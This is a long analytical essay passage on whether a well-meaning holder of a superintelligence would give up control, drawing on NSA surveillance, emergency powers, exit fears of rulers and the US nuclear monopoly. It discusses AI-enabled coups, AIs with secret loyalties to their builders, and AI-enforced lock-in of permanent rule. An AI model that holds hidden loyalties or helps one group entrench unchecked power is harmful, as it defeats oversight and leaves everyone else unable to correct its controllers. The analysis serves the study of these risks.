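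Hanson is right about the record he describes, but that record cannot rule out a sudden change. A trend drawn before 1945 would not have shown nuclear weapons. His point about weighing scenarios is harder for whoever controls the superintelligence to answer, because a permanent tyranny and a lethal rival are both extreme outcomes, and preventing either one makes the other more likely.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending free inquiry, proposes technical protection instead of surveillance. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could defend people against engineered diseases without anyone watching laboratories. The essay also warns that bans can slow legitimate users more than dangerous ones. If governments forbade an easier way to enrich uranium, companies making reactor fuel would obey, while North Korea might ignore the ban.

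The essay also argues that faster and more varied invention makes the world safer, because an antidote is then more likely to arrive with the danger or soon after it. A simple version of the urn shows how much this might help. Suppose there are 100 inventions, including one danger and its antidote. If people make them one at a time in random order, the danger comes first half the time. If they make them in batches of ten, the danger comes in an earlier batch than the antidote about 45 per cent of the time. This helps only a little if the danger does its harm at once. It helps more if people survive for a while after the danger appears, because faster invention then shortens the wait for the antidote.

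The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to catch. His example comes from Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a young scientist, Ye Wenjie, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises many would-be destroyers, so a society that becomes more oppressive will have more of them. He also suggests mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that people can foresee dangerous ones and avoid them.

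It is plausible that surveillance creates new attackers, but a novel is not evidence of how often this happens. The effect would have to be large to make surveillance useless. If a system stopped 90 per cent of attackers, it would have to make them ten times as numerous before as many got through as without it. A smaller effect could still lead to wider surveillance, because the holder would see new enemies appear and take them as proof that it needed to watch more closely.

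Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and looming, such as an army at the border, while a risk can be uncertain and distant, and may consist only of conditions that make later harm possible. Like preventive action, measures against risks have no obvious end, because those conditions are nearly everywhere. They fear that security measures could then spread into all of life, with a global elite deciding what counts as protecting humanity.

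### The American telephone records

Hobson and Corry expect security measures to spread. Other critics add that surveillance tends to continue after it stops being useful. The American government's bulk collection of telephone records is a good test of both claims because its origin, results and end are now public.

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection under a law that let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that nearly everyone's call records could be relevant, since an analyst might need any of them to trace a suspect's contacts. The controllers of a superintelligence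 could reason the same way about computers, since any of them might be part of a hidden project.

The rules required analysts to have a reasonable suspicion about a telephone number before they searched for it, but then allowed them to look at its contacts, those people's contacts, and one step further. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, a single search could bring in the records of more than 420,000 numbers. The NSA also broke the rules. In 2009 the court learned that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on a daily alert list had met the required standard.

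In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the board's five members wanted to end the programme, and two disagreed.

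Congress passed a law in 2015 that ended the bulk collection that November. The NSA then had to ask telephone companies for records connected to particular targets. Even so, in 2017 it obtained over 530 million records, including duplicates, linked to about 40 targets. The NSA later abandoned this narrower programme, and the legal authority for it lapsed in 2020.

The NSA's collection lasted about 14 years despite producing little, which supports the claim that surveillance stays in place. But it did end, through people the NSA did not control. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents about it to journalists in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised it, and Congress changed the law the next month. If nobody could check the holder of a superintelligence, the holder might face no equivalent of Snowden, the court or Congress.

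The holder would also find it harder to learn that its surveillance was useless. The board could check whether the records had helped in real investigations. But if a worldwide monitoring system found no secret AI projects, the holder couldn't tell whether the system had deterred them all or there had been none to deter.

One programme in one democracy is too little evidence to show how surveillance usually develops. This one also became public, and programmes that stayed secret may have lasted longer.

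### Could monitoring stop short of domination?

A holder that wanted to limit its own power could monitor only chips. Yonadav Shavit described one way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the AI model they were working on, and developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove where the model came from. Inspectors would check a sample of chips and track new ones from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. None of this requires reading private messages or following people.

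Inspectors would have to check more chips, though, as training runs came to need fewer. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips. If a training run used 100,000 of them, inspectors who checked 400 chips at random would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one from that run. If the same run needed only 410 chips, they would have to check about 98,000 to have the same chance.

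Someone would also have to keep lowering the size at which a training run counts as dangerous, because within a few years a rule written for 100,000 chips would miss most of the runs that mattered. Whoever can lower that threshold could in principle lower it until the rule covers everyone, or forbid new kinds of work.

Using AIs for surveillance would reduce some of its dangers. Harms's temporary AI reviewers could not gossip, blackmail anyone or keep a file, as long as outsiders could verify that the reviewers erased themselves and that no other copy of the data existed. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd considers surveillance by a loose coalition of AIs and the people who direct them. He mentions a suggestion that encryption might prevent a universal loss of privacy, but doesn't know whether it would.

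Even with perfect privacy, the holder could still destroy people's computers and decide which uses of a computer to forbid. By Pettit's definition, a holder that can change the rules whenever it likes dominates the people subject to them, even if the machines apply the current rules flawlessly and never show anyone the data.

Bostrom suggests designing the system so that it operates only with the permission of several independent parties, each of which sees only what it needs. The same arrangement could govern changes to the rules, but it would make necessary changes harder as well as abuses. Suppose there are five such parties. Each has an independent 20 per cent chance of supporting an abusive change, and an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a necessary one:

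| Votes needed | Chance that an abusive change passes | Chance that a necessary change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 67% | Over 99% |
| Three of five | 6% | 94% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

A holder that feared a worse superintelligence above all else would worry most that a necessary change would be blocked, so it would want to require few votes, or only its own. Outsiders would worry more about abuse. Requiring three votes looks like a reasonable compromise with these numbers, but it protects outsiders only if the parties are independent and some of them represent the people under surveillance. Five members of the holder's own group could satisfy the rule and leave everyone else as powerless as before.

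Privacy rules are harder to guarantee when the AI is corrigible. If the holder ordered its AI reviewers to keep the data after all, they would warn about the consequences and then obey. To make the rules permanent, the holder would have to build reviewers that refuse some of its orders, and then it could not correct them if the rules turned out to be wrong or out of date. The holder could instead make the rules reliable by giving outsiders a real share of control over the AI, but a frightened holder would resist that.

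## Why would temporary control be hard to give up?

Harms and Herd both expect the holder to eventually give up control, whether to laws that world leaders agree on or to a "sovereign" AI, which has good values and takes orders from nobody. Neither sets a date for the handover, so a sincere holder would have to choose one and could postpone the choice for decades without ever deciding to stay in power.

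A well-meaning holder of temporary control would have good reasons to hesitate before giving it up. A commenter on Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* objected that giving an AI values of its own looks irreversible, so nobody could do much if the values turned out to be wrong. The commenter added that people disagree about which values are correct and can't foresee the side effects of large changes, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution expected it to alter the climate. Another commenter, who wanted to give AI an artificial conscience, proposed testing and revising it until it was as near final as possible before releasing it. That is sensible advice, but a careful holder could keep delaying the release because there is always another test to run.

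### The value of one more year

Let V be the value of a good handover, and count a disastrous one as worth nothing. Each year of delay costs k, because people go on living under a power they cannot check and miss whatever a better arrangement would have given them. The holder uses the year to prepare, which lowers the chance of a disastrous handover by x. Waiting then gains xV and costs k, so it pays if:

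x > k/V

If k is 1 and V is 10,000, waiting is worthwhile whenever a year of preparation lowers the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. The same threshold applies the next year. If the holder could lower the risk by 0.02 points every year, it would wait a century under this rule, and the handover would then be only 2 points safer.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonisation by more than 10 million years, because the future could be so long and so large.

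But the rule above assumes that the holder can keep control safely for as long as it likes. Herd wants the sovereign AI built before a sociopath can take over, which implies that waiting has a risk of its own. Let h be the chance, each year, that control falls to someone worse, and let s be the chance that a handover made today would go well. Handing over today is worth sV. Waiting a year is worth (1 − h)(s + x)V − k, since the holder can make a good handover next year only if it is still in control. Waiting therefore pays if:

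x > (k/V + hs) / (1 − h)

When s is close to 1 and h is small, the condition is roughly x > k/V + h. If h is 1 per cent, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 1.01 percentage points, about a hundred times as much as before. Most delays would not achieve that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, it can fall by a full point only 20 times, so even a holder that met the condition at first could keep meeting it for at most 20 years.

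Preparation probably also becomes less useful as it goes on, because people find the biggest problems first. In the table below, a handover made at once has a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and each year of preparation removes a tenth of whatever risk remains:

| Yearly chance of losing control to someone worse (h) | How long the holder should wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 28 years |
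| 1% | 8 years |
| 2% | 2 years |
| 5% | Not at all |

A holder that assumed h, the yearly chance of losing control to someone worse, was zero when it was really 1 per cent would plan to wait 51 years. It would be waiting to avoid the 20 per cent chance that a handover on the first day would go wrong, but over those years it would have about a 40 per cent chance of losing control to someone worse.

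As the value of the future (V) grows, the ordinary harm from delay relative to that value (k/V) shrinks toward zero, but the chance of losing control (h) stays the same. A holder that thinks the future is almost infinitely valuable can therefore ignore the ordinary harm from delay, but not the chance of losing control.

### Which numbers would the holder get wrong?

The holder would probably underestimate h. It would think first of foreign rivals, which it watches closely, and less of a coup by its own security staff, a quarrel among its members or a poor choice of successor. Because it knows it means well, it may not count its own serious mistakes among the ways the world could end up in worse hands. It might also take a few years without trouble as proof of safety, but even if h were 1 per cent a year, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of ten years without trouble.

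A holder that was afraid enough to disable its rivals should find it hard to believe that h is near zero, so its fear is a reason to hand over control early. But it can also respond by lowering h, through more surveillance and firmer control of its own people. These measures were supposed to make a safe handover possible, but they also remove much of the reason to hurry. If they bring h down from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the recommended wait grows from 8 years to 28.

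The holder of temporary control could easily overestimate the benefit of keeping it for another year, since it has to guess how much it will learn in that time. It can test a new AI or constitution on a small scale, but it can't rehearse giving up control of the world. Its advisers could always name an unsolved problem in ethics or computer security, and they would risk much more blame for a disastrous handover than for recommending another year of study.

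The harm from delay, k, falls mostly on other people. If the holder's surveillance stops a scientist from doing her work, or a nation from governing itself, the holder may only read a brief mention of it in a report. People living under the holder's control might put k at 100 instead of 1. At that value, even with no risk of losing control, a year of waiting would be worthwhile only if it made the handover at least one percentage point safer. The holder could ask these people how much the delay harms them, but under that much surveillance they might not answer honestly.

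These mistakes need not all favour delay. A tired or guilty holder might exaggerate k, or one terrified of a coup might exaggerate h, and leave too soon. But a holder can leave too soon only once, whereas it can make the opposite mistake every year that it stays.

### Fear of punishment

By the time the holder considered stepping down, it might have sabotaged laboratories, spied on millions of people and approved the covert killings that Herd allows for. No one could punish it for this while it had a decisive advantage, but stepping down would expose it to punishment. This is the exit problem. People could face it even if their values hadn't changed, because they could reasonably fear prison.

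Research on political leaders suggests that such fears are realistic and affect what leaders do. Hein Goemans's *Which Way Out?* (2008) found that leaders who left office through a regular process, such as an election, usually kept their freedom, while most of those who were forced out went into exile or prison, or died. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), Alexandre Debs and Goemans argued that leaders make more concessions to avoid war when losing office is less dangerous for them. Their model correctly predicted which kinds of non-democratic government were more likely to go to war.

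The threat of punishment can also make it unsafe for leaders to give up power. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), Daniel Krcmaric compared leaders who were responsible for atrocities with leaders who were not. Before 1998, the two groups were about equally likely to go into exile. Since then, the guilty leaders have been about six times less likely to do so. Krcmaric argues that exile no longer protects them from international prosecution, so they have more reason to stay and fight.

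General Augusto Pinochet, who seized power in Chile in 1973, accepted defeat in a referendum in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990. Stepping down looked fairly safe, because his government had already decreed an amnesty for many of its crimes and he stayed on as head of the army for eight more years. Then, in October 1998, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. Britain eventually sent him home on health grounds, but other rulers could see that an amnesty in one country might not bind courts in another.

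A ruler can make stepping down safer by doing more harm first, as the Roman general Sulla did. He became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, had hundreds of opponents killed, gave up the office within about three years and died at home soon afterwards. He could retire safely partly because he had killed many of the people who might have taken revenge, and his former soldiers were still loyal to him.

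None of these rulers was the well-meaning holder described in the argument. If such a holder gave its members' suffering no more weight than anyone else's, their fate would hardly affect the calculation above. If each year out of power would bring them 5 units of expected harm from punishment, giving up power a year later would turn a loss of 1 unit from delay into a net gain of 4. With h at zero, the holder would then wait even if it was learning nothing. But with h at 1 per cent, the threshold for waiting would fall only from about 1.01 to 0.96 percentage points. So fear of punishment matters most to a selfless holder when it already feels secure.

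Fear of punishment could have a larger effect through other people. The officials who carried out the sabotage would also be at risk, and they might resist a handover that the leaders wanted. The holder might also see anyone who wanted to punish it as vengeful, and therefore as one of the worse actors it feared. Each new act of suppression would give more people a reason to want revenge, so giving up control would look more dangerous the longer the holder kept it.

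### What happens to emergency powers

No one has ever had to decide whether to give up a superintelligence. The closest common experience is a state of emergency, in which a government gets extra powers to deal with a danger and is supposed to return them afterwards. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, count at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2014.

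Such emergencies are associated with a loss of democracy. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, it would have a 3.5 per cent chance in a year of emergency, so most emergencies would still do no lasting damage.

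The exact figure depends on the analysis. The first edition of the same study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) explains the method. The study combined records of declared emergencies with ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, who had identified 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. It then allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed 86 per cent of the time.

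This does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. A country in serious trouble is more likely both to declare an emergency and to lose its democracy, and some leaders declare an emergency because they already intend to take over. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse.

The type of danger seems to matter. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic events that people had caused were associated with democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. One explanation is that human enemies are more useful to ambitious leaders than natural disasters are. Another is that everyone can see when a flood is over, but a government can always suspect that some of its enemies are still hiding. The holder's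 emergency would also be caused by people, and only the holder could declare it over.

A government can also replace one emergency with another. From 2015 onwards, Hungary's government justified successive emergencies by citing migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine, and often used the powers for purposes unrelated to the crisis, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a five-country comparison. France declared a state of emergency in 2015, when gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris. Before it ended in 2017, parliament wrote weaker versions of several of the powers into ordinary law. The Transnational Institute's *When a Temporary State of Emergency becomes Permanent* argues that this made the emergency permanent in effect.

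Hungary's leaders may have wanted power for its own sake, so their case is weak evidence about frightened but well-meaning controllers. The pandemic may be a better guide, because many governments were responding to a real danger. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that stronger rule of law went with a higher risk. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022), which covers a longer period, identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely to make them. The pandemic result suggests that governments used to obeying the law may still break it when they are alarmed, but it does not show that they keep the powers afterwards.

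### When such powers ended

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, studied 850 emergencies around the world and found that a fair share of countries restored their earlier institutions and civil liberties very quickly. Restoration took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency, and in some countries it may never have happened in practice. A controller with a decisive advantage would have more power than any constitution has granted.

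Before Sulla, the Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, so their power ended even if nobody acted. By contrast, whoever controls a superintelligence keeps that power until they act to give it up. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a modern version of the Roman rule, in which a state of emergency lapses unless parliament renews it by a larger majority each time, so a smaller and smaller minority can end it.

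An expiry date does little if the person with the power can extend it alone. An American national emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. But the share of constitutions that limit an emergency's length and require the legislature's approval to extend it rose from just under 19 per cent in 1979 to 35.9 per cent in 2017.

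Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in June 1975, jailed opponents and censored the press. Early in 1977 she chose to call an election, apparently expecting to win, and the emergency ended that March after she lost. The new government had her arrested in October, although a court released her the next day, and in 1978 parliament jailed her for about a week. She became prime minister again in 1980. She suffered much less than many fallen rulers, but a leader in the same position might still conclude that calling the election had been a mistake.

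In South Korea, people other than the president ended the emergency within hours. President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and ordered soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff helped keep the Assembly working, and some of the security forces hesitated. Assembly members voted before dawn to end martial law, and Yoon later lost his office. The end of the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records also depended on people outside the agency's control. Peltz finds a similar pattern across countries, with abuse less likely where a country has an independent high court and an opposition that can investigate the government.

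### What AI would change

South Korea's soldiers could hesitate because they were people. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators have so far had to rely on others to keep their power. A ruler needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and any of them may refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. This gives the ruler a reason to compromise and sometimes to step down.

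Forethought's report describes three ways AI could remove this check. Leaders could have a workforce of AIs loyal only to them. AIs could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. And a few people could have exclusive access to the abilities that matter most for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. According to the report, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to stage such a coup.

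A well-meaning holder could end up in a similar position without staging a coup. A corrigible superintelligence is already loyal to its principal, and the holder has exclusive access to it from the start. The holder could therefore stay in power without having to keep persuading soldiers or officials that the danger was still real. If the danger passed, they could not force the holder out by refusing to cooperate.

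Secret loyalties would make the handover harder. Before releasing a sovereign AI, the holder would have to be sure that it did not secretly serve one of the engineers who built it. Everyone else might treat the handover as a trick unless they were sure that the AI was not still loyal to the old holder. If such loyalties are hard to detect, the holder will have an honest reason to ask for another year of tests.

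Control could also last much longer than any human government has. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Past institutions have changed because their leaders died, their members came to want other things, or enemies defeated them. AI could counter each of these threats. An AI doesn't age, can compare its goals with stored copies and correct errors, and could enforce the institution's rules without human staff.

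An AI can protect an instruction from corruption by keeping several copies and following the version most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, the majority of three copies will be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. The AI can then repair the damaged copies and start the next year with a full set of correct ones. People who inherit a founder's wishes have no equally reliable way to check whether their own wishes still match.

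Their argument assumes that people can build AIs that reliably pursue the goals they are given, and that most of the world's economic and military power supports the institution or at least cannot defeat it. A holder with a corrigible superintelligence and a decisive advantage might meet both conditions alone. The argument shows that such an institution could last, but not that anyone would choose to create one.

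If a sovereign AI could make its mistakes permanent, its controllers have more reason to prepare carefully before releasing it. But if they keep preparing, their own rule could become permanent by default.

Until now, every ruler has lost power at death, if not before. Harms would like his five principals to be older people, so they would have to hand over power, or choose successors, within a few decades. Death would no longer end their control if the superintelligence found a way to stop human ageing, or if the principals told it to keep enforcing their last instructions after they died.

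## Have people who could strike first done so?

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and many came to see it as a hostile dictatorship. They could have attacked before it succeeded, but they neither did so nor issued an ultimatum. The political scientist George Quester treated this restraint as a puzzle in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000). The episode is the closest precedent for controllers of a superintelligence who are ahead of a dangerous rival and expect it to catch up.

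### A small arsenal

The monopoly was weaker than it looked. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". As the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts, he said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer. The government released official figures for these years only in 1993, according to the same organisation's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The Department of Energy gave lower numbers than Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics:

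| Year | Bombs according to the Department of Energy | Bombs according to Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

By either count, the arsenal was tiny at first and grew more than sevenfold between 1947 and 1949. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the early bombs were stored unassembled and that 39 men needed over two days to put one together. As late as 1948, the Air Force had only about 30 aircraft that could drop them.

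In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But they did not think it would defeat the Soviet Union by itself, or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The United States therefore did not have a decisive advantage.

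### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would be able to enter any country. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to use their vetoes to escape it. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

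Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls.

Each side wanted the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its project and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. The inspectors might have shown American planners what to hit. The Soviet Union would also have lost its veto in an organisation where the United States and its friends had most of the votes. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Neither government could credibly promise what it would do once the other had given up its protection.

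Stalin might have refused any plan, since in August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The UN commission approved a version of the American proposal in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposal went no further. To the Soviet government, the American offer to end its atomic monopoly looked like a way to make it permanent. A holder that sincerely offered to share control of its superintelligence could meet the same suspicion.

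### The law that shut out Britain

Meanwhile, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, written mainly by McMahon. It became law in August 1946 and stopped the government from giving atomic secrets to any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that their countries would keep cooperating after the war, but the agreement was secret, and McMahon later said he had not known about it.

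The law came too late to protect the most important secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had already described the bomb's design to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The law also gave Britain, which had been an ally throughout, another reason to build its own bomb, though it might have done so anyway. Britain made the decision in January 1947 and tested the bomb in 1952.

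Britain also lost a check on how the Americans used their weapons. In 1943 the two countries had promised not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent. Leading members of Congress were shocked to learn of this in 1947, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its veto in return for limited cooperation. The United States removed one of the few outside limits on its power even though it had no plan to rule anyone and trusted Britain more than almost any other country.

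### Who wanted to strike?

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, thought the world needed international control of atomic energy. He wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused, and he hoped the Soviets would give way. In a letter of May 1948, he accepted that Soviet forces might overrun western Europe in such a war and do irreparable damage, but wrote that "even at such a price, I think war would be worth while".

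That November, newspapers reported that Russell had called for an attack in a speech at Westminster School. He had described three possibilities: war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. Many people thought he was calling for the first. In 1953 he dismissed the story that he had supported preventive war as a communist invention, but in 1959 he told the BBC that it was "entirely true". He explained that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called. He had advocated an ultimatum backed by a real willingness to fight. Russell clearly fits the argument from fear, because he wanted to save humanity from something worse and had nothing personal to gain.

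The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, reportedly wanted an immediate attack without an ultimatum. People often quote him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quote comes from a February 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, which dates the remark to 1950. He was certainly fiercely anti-communist, but the exact words are second-hand.

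Some soldiers and politicians held similar views. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would let only firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's ability to make them before that country became a threat. In April 1948 Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany.

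The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945. But American leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a national ideal. A count of its open supporters would therefore understate how many people had considered it.

The best-known public calls by American officials for a preventive war came in August 1950, a year after the American nuclear monopoly ended. The Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". A few days later, a newspaper quoted General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, as saying that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to, and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. The timing fits the idea that fear of decline makes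 people want to strike. But the Korean War had begun that June, which also gave people a more immediate reason to want a war with the Soviet Union.

### How the government answered

The State Department disowned Matthews's speech the next day, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. On 1 September 1950 President Harry Truman told radio listeners that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries".

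His government had already rejected it in secret. Between February and April 1950, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote NSC-68, a review of American strategy. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he thought the danger of war was considerably greater than it had been the previous autumn. But NSC-68 still advised against attacking first. It predicted that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that the Soviet Union could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive".

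They rejected preventive war but left room for preemption. Because the first blow mattered so much with atomic weapons, they wanted American forces to strike as soon as the Soviet Union attacked or, if possible, before its blow landed.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that US officials took preventive war more seriously in the years after 1949 than most historians had realised. The "wasting asset" was the American nuclear lead, which officials expected to lose. In a memorandum of September 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". Within about a year he had firmly rejected the idea, in public and in official policy.

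Trachtenberg also found that American leaders were cautious in 1950 and 1951, when they thought their forces were weak, and became more willing to escalate in Korea once rearmament gave them the advantage. This is evidence against the hope that greater strength will make its holder calmer. Even so, neither president started the war that he had considered or heard others recommend.

### Why did the United States hold back?

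The shortage of bombs explains American restraint well for the first three years. It explains much less by 1952, when the United States had 841 bombs by the Department of Energy's count. It also can't explain why people who did not know the number, including most of Congress, did not demand an attack. A decisive advantage would, by definition, remove this obstacle. But if the sceptics are right that AI could not disarm a nuclear power, a similar obstacle would still protect the strongest rivals.

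The difficulty of dealing with the aftermath of an attack outlasted the shortage of bombs. Soviet scientists could have restarted their weapons program, so someone would have had to occupy or inspect the largest country in the world for as long as the danger lasted. American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million, and the Soviet army might meanwhile have held western Europe. The likely aftermath seems to explain restraint after 1949 better than the number of bombs does. A superintelligence would also remove much of this difficulty if it could run the surveillance and the machines that enforced its controller's orders.

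Moral aversion was real but limited. In July 1948 Truman told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. But in 1945 American aircraft had burned much of Tokyo and dropped atomic bombs on two cities. Truman's government seems to have been more averse to starting a war than to killing civilians during one.

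One wartime raid supports this reading. On 15 March 1945, about 600 American bombers destroyed a factory at Oranienburg, near Berlin, that processed uranium for the German atomic project. Groves wrote in his memoirs that he had asked for the raid to keep the factory out of the hands of the Soviet Union, then still an ally, and that a simultaneous attack on a nearby army headquarters disguised the raid's purpose. So the United States struck preventively at a future rival's resources when it could do so easily and secretly, in a war that was already under way. It also worked with Britain to buy up much of the world's known uranium.

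A well-meaning holder of a superintelligence would still be averse to mass killing, but that aversion would protect rivals less if the holder could disable their projects without killing anyone. The holder might also fear public revulsion less, because it would not depend on soldiers or voters the way Truman did.

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one about eight weeks later. Overconfidence postponed the decision about whether to strike, but it can't fully explain American restraint, because the United States still did not attack in 1950, when it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five. A superintelligence could probably estimate a rival's progress much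 better. Its controllers would then not overestimate how much time they had, although they might also learn that their lead was safe.

Many Americans also thought they could live with a Soviet bomb. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that fear of retaliation could keep two nuclear powers from attacking each other. China was a weaker rival, and President Lyndon Johnson's advisers discussed attacking its nuclear sites before it could test its first bomb. In September 1964, with the test close, they decided they would rather let it happen, partly because officials did not expect a few Chinese bombs to change the balance of power much.

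The American example shows that frightened leaders can let a hostile state become much stronger, but those leaders expected to survive the result. The holder of a superintelligence could not reassure itself this way if it expected the first rival that caught up to win permanently. This is the main reason to be careful with the example. The American leaders also had several practical reasons to wait, most of which a superintelligence would weaken.

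### The preemptive strike game

Historical cases mix fear with many other motives, but experimenters can remove one motive at a time. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game in which nobody gains money by attacking. Two players sat at separate computers with 1,500 yen each (roughly $15 at the time). For 60 seconds, each could push a button. The first to push paid 100 yen, which made the other player lose 1,000 yen and disabled that player's button. If neither pushed, both kept all their money.

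About half of the 32 players in this version pushed the button. They might have acted out of fear, or out of spite, because a successful striker ended up with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500. So the researchers ran another version in which only one player in each pair had a working button. Those players had no attack to fear, and only 1 of 26 pushed it.

The player with the only working button resembles a completely secure holder, and the result suggests that such a holder would rarely hurt others for no reason. But with one attack among only 26 people, the true rate could plausibly be almost 20 per cent. The other player would also never get a working button, so these people had no future threat to prevent, unlike a holder whose rivals might catch up.

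Later studies repeated the two-button version but not the one-sided version. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues gave each player 500 yen, and a player who was struck lost 400. The game's inventors tested it again on 176 Japanese students in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), where victims lost 500 of their 1,000 yen. A strike cost 100 yen in every study.

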